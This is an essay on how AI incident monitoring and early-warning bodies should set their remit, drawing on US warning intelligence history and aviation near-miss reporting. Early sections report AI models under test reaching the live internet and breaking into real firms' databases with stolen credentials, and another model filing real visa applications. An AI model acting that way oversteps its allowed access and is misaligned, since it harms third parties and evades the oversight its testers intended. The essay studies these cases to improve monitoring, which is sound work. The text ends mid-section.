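# The remit of AI incident monitoring and early-warning bodies: what they should watch for, and whether to divide the work

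## What a monitoring body's remit decides

An AI incident monitoring body is an organisation, or an office inside one, that collects information about harmful or dangerous events involving AI and passes some of it to people who can act. An early-warning body looks for signs that something harmful is coming. The remit of either body is what its founders authorise and expect it to watch, collect and report on. They can limit the remit to attacks and imminent dangers or extend it to any major development in AI. They can also give the whole job to one unit or split it among several. Military intelligence, aviation and public health faced these choices decades before AI developers did.

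Several events in 2026 made the choice pressing for AI. In one, a Claude model made by the US company Anthropic broke into a real firm during a capture-the-flag exercise, a test in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice network to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that there was no internet connection, but there was one because Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercise had misunderstood each other. The fictional target shared its name with a real web domain, and when the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company. Nobody was physically harmed, but across four separate runs the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

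Claude models entered three organisations in this way. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic had missed it too. It found the break-ins, the earliest from April, when it searched 141,006 old test runs in late July. It ran the search because its rival OpenAI had just disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Within a week Meta disclosed a similar case (Pardesi and Dey, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, 2026).

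Whether a monitoring body would have had a duty to notice the break-in depends on its remit. An agency that tracks hostile hackers would have found no hacker behind it. A data-protection office would have had an interest only if the data involved included personal information. An accident board that counts deaths and injuries would have had no casualties to record. A unit that watches for new AI capabilities would have learned little, since the models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The case best fits a body that collects near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. The law does not reliably fill the gap. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote on 30 November that no breakout had clearly met California's reporting threshold, which New York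 and Illinois will share from 2027. They also found the position under EU law uncertain.

### From intake to escalation

Monitoring bodies in different fields do much the same work in much the same order. In *Acute public health events assessed by the Alert and Response Operations teams* (2020), the World Health Organization's regional offices describe detecting, verifying and assessing outbreaks, then informing member states. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* gives the names that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, used for each stage of its early-warning system for herding communities in Ethiopia. An unverified rumour or report is a signal. It becomes an event once staff verify it, and an alert only if they also assess the risk and find that it requires a response.

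Some bodies also investigate causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists this as one reason companies cooperate with the board.

A monitoring body's remit covers both intake and escalation. Intake is everything the body may receive or collect, whether or not it acts on it. Escalation is passing a matter up to people who can act, and an escalation rule states which matters qualify. A body can take in a great deal and still escalate rarely. In an extreme case, Anthropic widened its later search to about 481 million transcripts, the written records of what its models did. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic ended with four incidents, all of which it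 already knew about.

Most monitoring is harder than that, because Anthropic held the records and knew what it was looking for. Even so, its earlier, narrower search went wrong at intake, when an automated tool for picking out runs that might have had internet access missed a batch that did. That batch included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which staff found in August while assembling records for an outside reviewer. No escalation rule could have caught the break-in earlier, because the tool hadn't picked out that run for review.

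Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reports stay with a state agency that has little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

### Incidents, near misses and warnings

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI tool that accidentally deletes all of a company's code, one of the cases Wei and Heim mention, would count as harm to property.

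Some definitions of "incident" include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In 2026 another Anthropic model under test was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and reported no damage to its systems, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

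The terms used in warning come from military intelligence, and the usual guide to them is Cynthia Grabo, a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take before attacking, and an indication as evidence that the step is under way. For example, "calls up its reservists" is an indicator on a watch list, and a report that the call-up has begun is an indication. A watch list for loss of control, the state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system, might include "disables its own monitoring software", and a log of a model doing so would be the indication.

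Strategic warning comes early enough for decision-makers to choose countermeasures, as when an analyst sees a large deployment of forces and concludes, weeks ahead, that an attack is likely. Tactical warning comes when the attack is under way or too close to call off, as when a radar operator sees aircraft heading for their target. Founders who limit a monitoring body to "imminent threats" are therefore asking for something close to tactical warning, perhaps without meaning to.

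### Choices inside a remit

The choice between covering actual harm and covering potential harm shapes most existing rules. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential ones "AI hazards", and leaves each jurisdiction to decide which to address. Legislators have mostly chosen actual harm. The weakness of that choice is that the people who see the danger may never see the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that discovers its model has helped someone with a weapon, where any injury happens out of the developer's sight.

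Founders also have to decide whether the body should watch for attacks by people or failures of systems. Wei and Heim describe security work as protecting AI systems from outsiders, and safety work as protecting outsiders from AI systems. Different regulators have usually handled the two. A practical reason to keep them separate is that details of a security hole can help the next attacker, while people can learn from a safety hazard only if they hear about it. The Claude break-in belongs in both categories. It had the effects of a computer crime, but the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

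Slow trends raise a different difficulty, because they don't happen on a particular date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition": harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no beginning or end to report. A rule triggered by the presence of harm would fire every day, and one triggered only by a discrete event would never fire.

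New capabilities pose a similar problem, because testers may find that a model can do something dangerous before anything has happened. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, found no broad US requirement to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not caused concrete harm.

The last choice is whether to cover models that the public cannot use. Sidhu and colleagues restrict their survey of monitoring to deployed systems. This limit is common, but it would exclude the Claude break-in, which happened in testing. Arnold and Llerena favour a wider limit, arguing that developers are likely to be the first users of their own most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, also recommends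 covering training, evaluation and internal use.

### Reasons for a narrow remit

The plainest reason a monitoring body's remit matters is that somebody has to read what comes in. Sidhu and colleagues expect the burden of checking alerts to grow as AI systems and their monitors multiply. Wei and Heim write that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm a reporting system with material of doubtful use, such as ordinary product complaints.

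A warning also has to persuade the person who receives it. Grabo lists confidence in the briefer among the things that determine whether a policymaker takes in a warning. A body that raises the alarm over every chatbot scandal would presumably lose that confidence quickly. But even a good record doesn't guarantee that policymakers will believe a warning. Grabo recalls that analysts using her method correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. She also recalls a newcomer to the field remarking that they couldn't have done a very good job, since no one believed them.

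A monitoring body must act quickly when danger is close. California allows 15 days for most incident reports but 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A team that must respond to the 24-hour reports has little time left to study trends.

Lawyers also want a clear remit because vague duties are easy to dodge. When the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for those same problems. Wei and Heim, who recount this, also describe a precise rule that failed. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Clarity helps, but a clear rule can still exempt incidents that should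 be reported.

The remit also affects how much work falls on those who report, including companies that need their engineers to contain a breach. California's emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state's law does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena would rather reduce the work of reporting than cover fewer incidents. They suggest a short notice at first, with details later, and periodic or anonymised reports for events that can wait.

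### Reasons for a wide remit

A body that watches only for a fixed list of incidents can miss the ones nobody anticipated. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds, which is the situation its models faced in the break-ins. A narrow legal definition can also miss incidents. Arnold and Llerena object to rules that require a developer to report only if a model used deception and thereby showed a greater risk of catastrophe, because establishing those facts usually takes the kind of inquiry that a report is supposed to start.

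Small harms can also add up. EU rules for the financial sector already require firms to count computer incidents together when they share a root cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent in the AI laws they examined. A body that receives only severe cases cannot add up the small ones.

Early signs tend to look minor. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system limited to serious harm would have discarded nearly everything it could have learned from. Grabo makes a similar point about intelligence: reports that seemed unreliable or even ridiculous on arrival later proved highly relevant, provided that an analyst had kept them. Hindsight makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because reviewers of a crisis search for the reports that pointed to it and don't count the ones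 that led nowhere. Grabo's evidence is therefore a good reason to keep minor reports but a weaker reason to escalate them.

Much of the disagreement eases when intake and escalation are decided separately. Holding senior decision-makers' attention and staying credible depend mainly on what a body escalates, while catching surprises and small harms depends on what it takes in. Some disagreement remains because a wide intake takes reporters' time whether or not their reports are escalated, and someone still has to sort them.

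### One unit or several

With a single unit, people reporting incidents don't have to guess whom to tell. The US Coast Guard runs one, the National Response Center, which receives reports of environmental damage, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the agency responsible. A single office is also more likely to connect related reports. Grabo lists breakdowns of communication between collectors, analysts and agencies among the recurring errors in warning work.

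Separate units make sense where purposes conflict. A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies to account for them, and Wei and Heim find that few do both, because companies disclose less when they expect to be fined for it. This is why US pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. More channels can also reach more people who have relevant information, but combining what they report takes extra work.

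Grabo wanted warning specialists to be free of the daily work of reporting on a crisis. Analysts who write the daily news have to leave out items that are old, tenuous or contradictory, and a warning may depend on those items.

The obvious compromise is a single intake point that passes reports to separate offices, as the Coast Guard's center already does. For AI, someone would still have to write the rule for routing reports. A report that a model had entered a stranger's database during a test could go to the cybersecurity agency, the data regulator or the people who study AI failures, and the intake staff would have to choose one or send it to all three.

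## The US Watch Committee and its successors

The United States created the Watch Committee in 1950 to tell its leaders whether the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack. Several agencies ran it jointly until 1975. Its history is useful for judging remits because officials tried a narrow remit and later a wide one, and the CIA has released many of the papers in which they argued over the wording.

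### Check lists, then a committee

After communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, British and American analysts began looking for signs that the Red Army would take Berlin next. The British drew up a "check list" of steps that would reveal Soviet intentions in East Germany and passed it to the Americans in the weeks before the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. American officials then wrote a much longer list of 112 indicators, which London cut to 81, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter in a history of how Canada and its allies watched for war.

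Early in 1949 the State Department proposed an interagency committee to watch for the items on the list and pool evidence of Soviet plans for war. The CIA resisted because it regarded this as its own task. As a compromise, each agency was to name two "Check List officers" who would meet informally. By January 1950 the Army thought this too weak, and the State Department agreed. State Department officials argued that the agencies had to compare and evaluate their reports together, not just swap them. The agencies were still negotiating a charter when North Korea invaded the South in June.

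The invasion settled the matter, and within weeks an interagency committee was meeting regularly, according to *Warning Intelligence* (1987) by Grabo, who worked for the committee as a researcher and writer throughout its existence. By November the committee had a watch room staffed around the clock, with teletype links to the other agencies.

In December 1950 the agencies' joint advisory committee approved the new body's name and mission. According to a paper released by the CIA, the Watch Committee was to "collect, evaluate, analyze, and report indications of Soviet-Communist intentions of hostile action". This wording names the adversary but leaves "hostile action" vague, since it could mean an invasion or extend to a coup or an economic blockade.

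Officials soon disagreed about how far to extend the committee's remit. In 1952 the CIA urged it to follow economic, industrial and political indications as well as military ones. Walter Bedell Smith, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies as Director of Central Intelligence, argued that economic and political aggression had become more likely than military aggression, at least for the next few years. A review led by the CIA's Huntington Sheldon considered the committee's future in 1953 and 1954.

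The papers from that review show that officials paid close attention to individual words. One draft, in the CIA's *Ad Hoc IAC Committee (Watch) Work Sheet Re Working Group*, would have required a full-time staff to keep a complete file of all available indications of Soviet-Communist preparations for attack. According to the CIA (1954) minutes of 15 January, one member found "preparations for attack" looser than the wording elsewhere in the draft. Another, a Mr Trueheart, asked whether "complete" and "all" would favour quantity over quality.

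A further draft, the CIA's *Duties and Responsibilities of National Indications Center*, separated the committee's work from that of the analysts who wrote national estimates, which were long-range assessments agreed by the agencies. Those analysts would review all the evidence from time to time, while the committee would look continuously for signs of "imminent hostilities". These drafts dealt only with war, and Grabo's accounts of the work are mostly about military threats. The CIA's broader proposal seems to have had little lasting effect on the committee.

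The committee still had a narrow subject, but it needed a wide range of information to cover it. Within months of the 1954 reorganisation, CIA officials pointed out that the committee also had to know what the United States and its allies were doing abroad. Otherwise, it might mistake a Soviet reaction to an American move for preparation for an attack, or dismiss real preparation as a reaction. The dispute went up to the president. The National Security Council, his senior advisory body on defence, agreed to give the committee all significant information bearing on its mission, however sensitive, including information on American diplomatic and military actions.

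### The weekly routine

The 1954 reorganisation also produced the National Indications Center, the committee's full-time staff, drawn from several agencies. Under the January 1954 draft, the staff would assess each new indication with whichever agency knew the subject best, maintain maps and charts, and agree with committee members on what to bring to meetings. The members were senior intelligence officers, according to *Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article in a CIA journal. They met once a week, or more often on request, and reported to the heads of intelligence and to policymakers.

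The indicator lists included the recall of reservists, troops leaving their usual barracks and the readiness of aircraft. Some officials who used the lists distrusted them. The State Department worried that approved lists would make watching mechanical. A senior CIA official admired the Air Force's wall-mounted indications board but called it "incipiently dangerous" on its own, and thought well-trained people mattered more.

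Each report ended with a judgment that there was a threat of new military action, that there was none, or something in between. Grabo calls the routine negative report a kind of insurance, because it shows that someone has examined the possible indications. If a body reports only when it is alarmed, its readers can't tell whether silence means that it found nothing or that nobody looked.

A negative judgment can also be badly wrong. In October 1950, as American and allied forces drove north through Korea towards the Chinese border, the Watch Committee's direct predecessor reported that China had probably decided against open intervention. Within a week, those forces met Chinese troops. Grabo explains in *Strategic Warning* that analysts had assumed China would want to step in early, before its ally lost more ground, so they read the weeks of delay as a decision to stay out.

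The North Korean invasion four months earlier had been a different kind of failure. For at least a year, about one report a month had given a date for a North Korean attack. When another report gave June as the date, analysts gave it no more weight than the rest, and Grabo thinks the evidence gave them no reason to. The agencies had collected little intelligence on North Korea, which she attributes mainly to their disbelief that an attack would come.

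Some analysts had forecast both events, as Grabo recalls elsewhere, but the official judgments did not follow them. She blames the search for agreement. In her experience, the people who read a crisis correctly were usually a minority inside every agency, so a dissenting footnote from one agency didn't help, and adding participants tended to weaken the judgment. Widening or narrowing an interagency committee's remit would not fix this weakness.

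Grabo also found that evidence often gets worse as an attack gets closer, contrary to what many people assume, which is a reason to be careful with the word "imminent". Moving armies and supplies takes weeks or months and is hard to hide, but the last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, leave few traces. Timing is also easy to change. She cites a study of 162 planned attacks in which about 44% were postponed and about 5% went ahead early. In 1945, Japanese forces in Manchuria watched the Soviet build-up for seven months and correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack and would be ready at any time after 1 August. They still had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of 8 August.

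A warning body that must establish that an attack is imminent before it issues a warning may wait for evidence that never arrives. Grabo instead proposed judging whether an attack was probable and treating its timing as a separate, harder question.

### From four adversaries to any major event

In March 1975 the government replaced the Watch Committee with a Special Assistant for Strategic Warning and a small Strategic Warning Staff. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, set out their duties in a directive (Director of Central Intelligence, 1975). Stansfield Turner, then Director, signed a very different one in 1979 (Director of Central Intelligence, 1979). The three sets of duties compare as follows.

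| Year | What the body was to warn about | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | "Soviet-Communist intentions of hostile action" | The Watch Committee, later with a full-time staff |
| 1975 | Military action abroad by the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China or North Korea | A Special Assistant and the Strategic Warning Staff |
| 1979 | "Foreign events of major importance to the security of the United States" | All agencies, coordinated by a National Intelligence Officer for Warning |

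Colby's charge was the narrowest of the three. It covered cases in which one of four named adversaries was "considering" military action beyond its borders, or was using its forces abroad in a way that might lead to a confrontation with the United States. The Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 would have counted only if it drew in one of the four, and a revolution in a friendly country would not have counted. But the word "considering" let the staff warn long before an attack was close, which fits Grabo's view of timing.

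Colby also changed the escalation rule. The Watch Committee had reported every week whether or not it saw a threat. The Special Assistant was instead to issue a warning notice when the situation warranted one. Colby, as Director, would then notify the president and the National Security Council, though in an emergency the Special Assistant could write to them directly. The Special Assistant could decide whether to issue other reports on the state of warning, so the charge no longer required a weekly report when no threat was seen.

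Turner's directive defined warning as the measures that agencies took, and the intelligence they produced, to keep the president, the National Security Council and the armed forces from being surprised by major foreign events. These events did not have to be attacks. An oil embargo or the fall of an allied government could qualify.

He divided this much larger job among several groups:

- All intelligence organisations and their staff had a duty to detect developments that called for warning and to raise them promptly.
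- The National Intelligence Officers, senior officials who each covered a region or subject, had to review the dangers in their fields at least monthly.
- The National Intelligence Officer for Warning coordinated the whole, looked out for conflicting interpretations among the agencies and recommended when to warn the president.
- The Strategic Warning Staff continued under that officer and concentrated on the threat of war.
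- The Defense Department kept its own separate systems for tactical warning of an attack already launched.

Turner's arrangement answers some of Grabo's complaints. An officer whose job includes looking for dissenting interpretations is better placed than a committee to notice a minority that is right. But Turner also told the officer to rely on existing organisations as far as possible, so although the remit was very wide, people with other work did most of the watching.

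A CIA memorandum from September 1979, signed by an official named Cochran, gives some idea of the result. The warning outlook filed with it begins with Leonid Brezhnev's growing senility and the struggle over who would succeed him as Soviet leader, which might make Soviet policy erratic. It then discusses a coup in Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union invaded that December. A staff that watched only for signs of military preparation would have had less reason to begin with Brezhnev's health. Cochran also argued that warning had to stay separate from agreed estimates, because the process of reaching agreement nearly always lagged well behind events.

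The post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning lasted from 1978 to 2011, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025). No specialist of equal standing seems to have taken over the work. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) cites two historians of warning, Gentry and Gordon, who hold that American intelligence has relied since the post's abolition on the principle that every analyst is a warning analyst. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's intelligence directorate also lost its independent deputy for warning.

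### Grabo's limits on the subject

Grabo saw that the logic of warning has no natural stopping point. A coup in Bolivia, a kidnapped diplomat or a civil war in Lebanon could each matter to the United States, so warning could be "an almost unlimited responsibility" covering nearly any development anywhere. In practice, she wrote, the term had a restricted meaning, with four classes of event:

- direct action by hostile states against the United States or its allies, using regular or irregular forces;
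- other developments, especially conflicts, that affected American security and might involve those hostile states;
- significant military action between other countries that were not American allies;
- the threat of terrorist action.

She thought no directive could settle in advance when a situation becomes a matter for warning analysts, so she didn't treat the list as a mechanical test. Berlin was on their agenda for years, while the Taiwan Strait was on it only intermittently.

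Her position on terrorism changed. In *Warning Intelligence* she named four newer subjects on which policymakers had begun to expect warning: economic shocks such as the 1973 oil crisis, possible Soviet cheating on arms-control agreements, the drug trade, and terrorism. She thought experts on each subject could mostly handle them. In her 2002 book she put terrorism in the main list, and in its introduction she named the attacks of 11 September 2001 as one of the developments that had changed the nature of warning.

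Her reason for leaving subjects out is more useful than the list itself, because it doesn't depend on how serious a threat is. She considered whether the evidence was scattered across many specialities, and she set terrorism aside even though she thought it possibly the most difficult warning problem of all. Preparations for war show up in troop movements, logistics, propaganda and diplomacy, and an expert in one of these may not know what the others have seen, so a central unit is useful for combining the evidence. The newer subjects tended to need particular kinds of collection, such as penetrating a terrorist group, and specialists in the subject could interpret the results.

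On that reasoning, a subject should move into the central unit when the evidence about it becomes spread across several groups of experts. Terrorism probably met that condition well before 2002. In a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) notes that studies written before the 2001 attacks had already recommended closer cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which suggests that no single group had all the evidence.

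### Specialists or every analyst

Grabo wanted some analysts to work only on warning. She argued that people who write the daily news have to leave out old and doubtful items. In a crisis, analysts on the news desk also face a flood of new reports and constant demands for briefings, so they have no time to go back to a half-forgotten item from two months ago. The night duty officer may know the latest reports best but may never have seen the earlier material.

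This problem is worse because evidence fades before an attack. If the large preparations finished ten days ago, the daily publication has little new to report, and both its readers and the analysts who write it may conclude that the danger has passed. Secrecy can also keep evidence out of the daily publication. In October 1962, the agencies could not mention the Soviet missiles in Cuba in any of their usual publications during the week between the missiles' discovery and President Kennedy's speech.

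Grabo still called it a mistake to leave warning to a few specialists, because an expert on an obscure subject, such as railway capacity, may be the first to notice that something is wrong. She wanted a small group that worked only on warning, with other analysts passing on what they noticed. In a serious crisis, however, the watchers' work tended to merge with daily reporting and estimating, according to *Monitoring of War Indicators*.

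The CIA's analytic directorate took the opposite view, that every analyst is a warning analyst. Analysts who know a country best are the most likely to notice a change there, and if there is a separate warning office, everyone else may leave the responsibility to it. The doctrine also requires no extra staff, although Davis's account suggests that it weakened warning in other ways. He allowed that the doctrine was probably true "if intent rather than effect is the standard". He estimated that the CIA kept a rough balance between tactical work and longer-range analysis at least through the 1980s. Staff cuts in the 1990s fell more heavily on the longer-range side, and after September 2001 the agencies moved still more people to tactical warning. A duty shared by all analysts is apparently easy to cut because no particular office has to close.

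Proctor, a former senior analyst in the Defense Department's warning network, finds no good evidence for Grabo's view that warning analysts need a special temperament. He thinks most good analysts could learn to attend to what is possible as well as to what is most likely. He is much less hopeful about ordinary branches and divisions. Their customers want current reporting, promotion may depend on how much analysts publish, and the branches have settled positions to defend. An analyst with the right outlook would still work to those priorities.

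His evidence comes from the published literature, discussions with 11 practitioners and a workshop. It shows how people in the field understand their work, but it doesn't compare how often each arrangement caught a threat, and he doesn't claim that it does. The argument about incentives is still persuasive, partly because Davis had described resources moving in the same direction two decades earlier.

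Proctor's other contribution is to split warning into functions, so that the question becomes which office does which part:

- **Exploratory warning** surveys the whole field, looks for new threats and decides which ones deserve attention. It informs choices about strategy and resources.
- **Transition warning** follows a known threat over time, usually with indicators, to see whether it is moving from possible to probable.
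- **Dynamic warning** covers the crisis itself, when speed and detail matter most. It is close to the older idea of tactical warning.
- **Explicit warning** gets the message to a particular person with the power to act, in a form that person will understand and trust. It goes on alongside the other three.

The Watch Committee mainly did transition warning, the category in which Proctor places most defence warning. Its weekly report also gave some explicit warning. It had little exploratory work to do, since its charge had already named the adversary. Turner's 1979 system gave the exploratory and transition work to the regional officers and ordinary analysts, most of the dynamic work to the Defense Department, and the job of warning top officials to the National Intelligence Officer for Warning.

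Proctor accepts that kind of division, as long as each of the four functions is assigned to someone. He worries that if warning is left to every analyst, exploratory work will go undone because no customer is asking for it that day. Dedicated warning teams have their own problems, including rivalry with other offices and poor access to leaders. He doubts that a warning officer is the best person to bring a leader bad news, and thinks the regular briefer, whom the leader already trusts, may do better.

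He also describes a trade-off in escalation. Analysts who warn only when a threat crosses a set threshold issue few warnings and may appear not to be watching, while those who report every slight change in the outlook tire their readers. The Watch Committee's fixed weekly report avoided part of this problem, because its readers already expected it and a report with little news took little of their attention.

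### Threats that were not on the list

The strongest reason to worry about a narrow remit is that it affects what people collect as well as what they report. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, compares this to searching under a streetlight. An agency asks its collectors about the threats it knows, and the information they return strengthens its belief that those threats are the ones that matter. A body with a fixed list of adversaries could therefore have excellent files on them without knowing that it was missing other threats.

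Bar calls a surprise "situational" when it comes from a known threat that seemed unlikely, and "fundamental" when nobody had considered the possibility. Iran in 1979 is his clearest example of a fundamental surprise. American, British, French and Israeli services did not understand how much support the Shah's opponents had, or who their leader Ayatollah Khomeini was. They had left the study of Iranian opinion largely to SAVAK, the Shah's own security service, and Bar observes that no such service will readily tell foreigners that it is failing at its main task.

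Iran seems to count against a narrow list, because Colby's 1975 definition would have excluded it, but a longer list may not have helped. Iran was an important ally that ordinary analysts already covered, and a warning officer with a wider remit would have been reading the same reports, which drew on SAVAK. A wider remit helps most when the officer can also order new collection. Turner gave his National Intelligence Officer for Warning only the right to advise on collection, and only in response to "developing warning situations", by which point somebody has already noticed the threat.

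Bar counts the Arab uprisings that began in 2010 as another fundamental surprise, in which Western agencies again trusted the security services of the governments about to fall. The post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning still existed, and its 1979 charge was broad enough to cover such events. That mandate evidently had not changed where the agencies got their information.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are harder to classify. Bar suggests that they may count as a fundamental surprise, since American collection requirements did not include hijacked airliners used as weapons. Davis, working from the public record, concludes that the agencies had warned clearly and often of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that officials had believed them. But the government did not provide protection on a matching scale, which would have been expensive and unpopular. Both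 accounts can be right, because the threat was on the list but the method was not. An entry as general as "terrorism" can be specific enough to justify locking cockpit doors but too vague to stop a particular plot.

Many surprises have come from threats already on the list. Israeli intelligence had ample evidence before the 1973 war that Egypt and Syria intended to attack, but explained it away as an exercise. American intelligence accepted the Israeli reading and repeated it back to Israel, which made both sides more confident. Bar puts the Hamas attack of October 2023 in the same class, because Israel knew Hamas extremely well. Korea in 1950 falls between Bar's two types. The watchers were there to detect a Communist attack, but they had hardly looked for this one because they didn't believe it would happen.

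The two kinds of surprise differ most clearly in their aftermath. In 1973 Israel could quickly use intelligence capabilities it had held in reserve, because it had spent years preparing for those enemies. After the Iranian revolution, Western agencies had few people who understood the new clerical rulers, and Bar says the regime remained an enigma for years. Extra money shortens the delay only a little, since it takes time to train linguists and learn how a society works. An agency that leaves a threat off its list therefore misses the warning and is also slow to understand the threat once it appears.

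Bar's remedy is for analysts to regularly pick out unlikely, high-stakes scenarios, list the signs that each was becoming real, and assign some intelligence collection to them. He accepts that many of these scenarios would never occur and that no service can cover every possibility. Grabo had reached a similar diagnosis in 2002, when she put poor perception of unlikely but very dangerous threats first among recurring errors and said it led to too little collection. The indicator method she used for known enemies, which some proposals for AI warning now borrow, can also work for such scenarios, but only after someone has imagined them.

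Proctor discusses a proposal by Clarke and Eddy for a small, elite warning office in the White House with a "broad, even intentionally vague, mandate" to look across all departments for emerging threats. He thinks the office would suit exploratory warning and that its location would help it reach the president. But he can't see how it would follow known threats over months or handle a crisis, and he expects it to face most of the same difficulties as earlier warning offices inside the intelligence agencies.

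## Aviation's separate bodies for accidents and near misses

Aviation safety staff look for mistakes and faults instead of enemies, and they often depend on the people who made a mistake to report it. In the United States, three federal agencies share the work:

- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. Its chair, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described a remit that covers all civil aviation accidents and serious incidents, but only defined kinds of accident on roads, railways, pipelines and water.
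- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, punishes people who break them and runs air traffic control.
- NASA, which does aeronautical research as well as space exploration, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It takes confidential reports of near misses and hazards from anyone who sends one.

NASA can't punish a pilot who admits to a mistake. The FAA gave it the job after a crash in 1974.

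### The near miss before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles airport, outside Washington, because Washington National had stopped accepting landings. A controller cleared them for the approach when they were 44 nautical miles out and gave them no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude for the last part of the approach. He noticed that the chart gave 3,400 feet for a stretch further out, but decided this did not apply to him. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

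Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They realised it when they went over the chart afterwards, and they told United through an internal scheme that let pilots report anonymously without punishment. According to the NTSB's accident report, United contacted FAA staff in the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and normally follow the flight on radar. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent a notice to its own crews, but according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), there was no accepted way to warn other airlines.

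This near miss is usually given as the reason the reporting system exists, but the accident report suggests that missing information was only part of the problem. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA about such clearances in 1967. TWA wrote to the FAA in July 1970 to warn that the confusion could end in disaster. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it six months later. A report from United would have repeated a concern the FAA had already heard at least twice, and could have done more good by reaching TWA's pilots directly.

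### Why the reports went to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA responded in spring 1975 with its own reporting scheme. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the scheme received no reports in six months.

Distrust of the FAA came partly from its earlier study of near collisions. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, contributors to that study believed that the FAA had manipulated their data or left some out. Connell recalls the airline pilots' union telling the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to sponsor a system run by NASA, which already had researchers working on human error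 in flying. Aviation groups would not recommend the system to their members until the FAA also agreed to remove airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database.

ASRS opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) found in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that about 99% of the people who reported gave NASA their names. The contrast with the FAA's scheme doesn't prove that the change of agency made the difference, because the new system also had the backing of the aviation groups and, by Connell's account, strong promises of immunity.

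In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to remove the immunity and keep only the confidentiality. At the time, a single report shielded everyone involved in an incident. Bond said this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He said at least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule. He also claimed the FAA already knew about most of the reported problems.

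Aviation groups replied that the abuses were few and that only about 3% of reports dealt with enforcement matters. They expected people to stop reporting if they thought a report might no longer protect them. After a congressional hearing, the FAA accepted a compromise that narrowed the immunity and wrote the ban on using reports for enforcement into its regulations.

### One report, from form to alert

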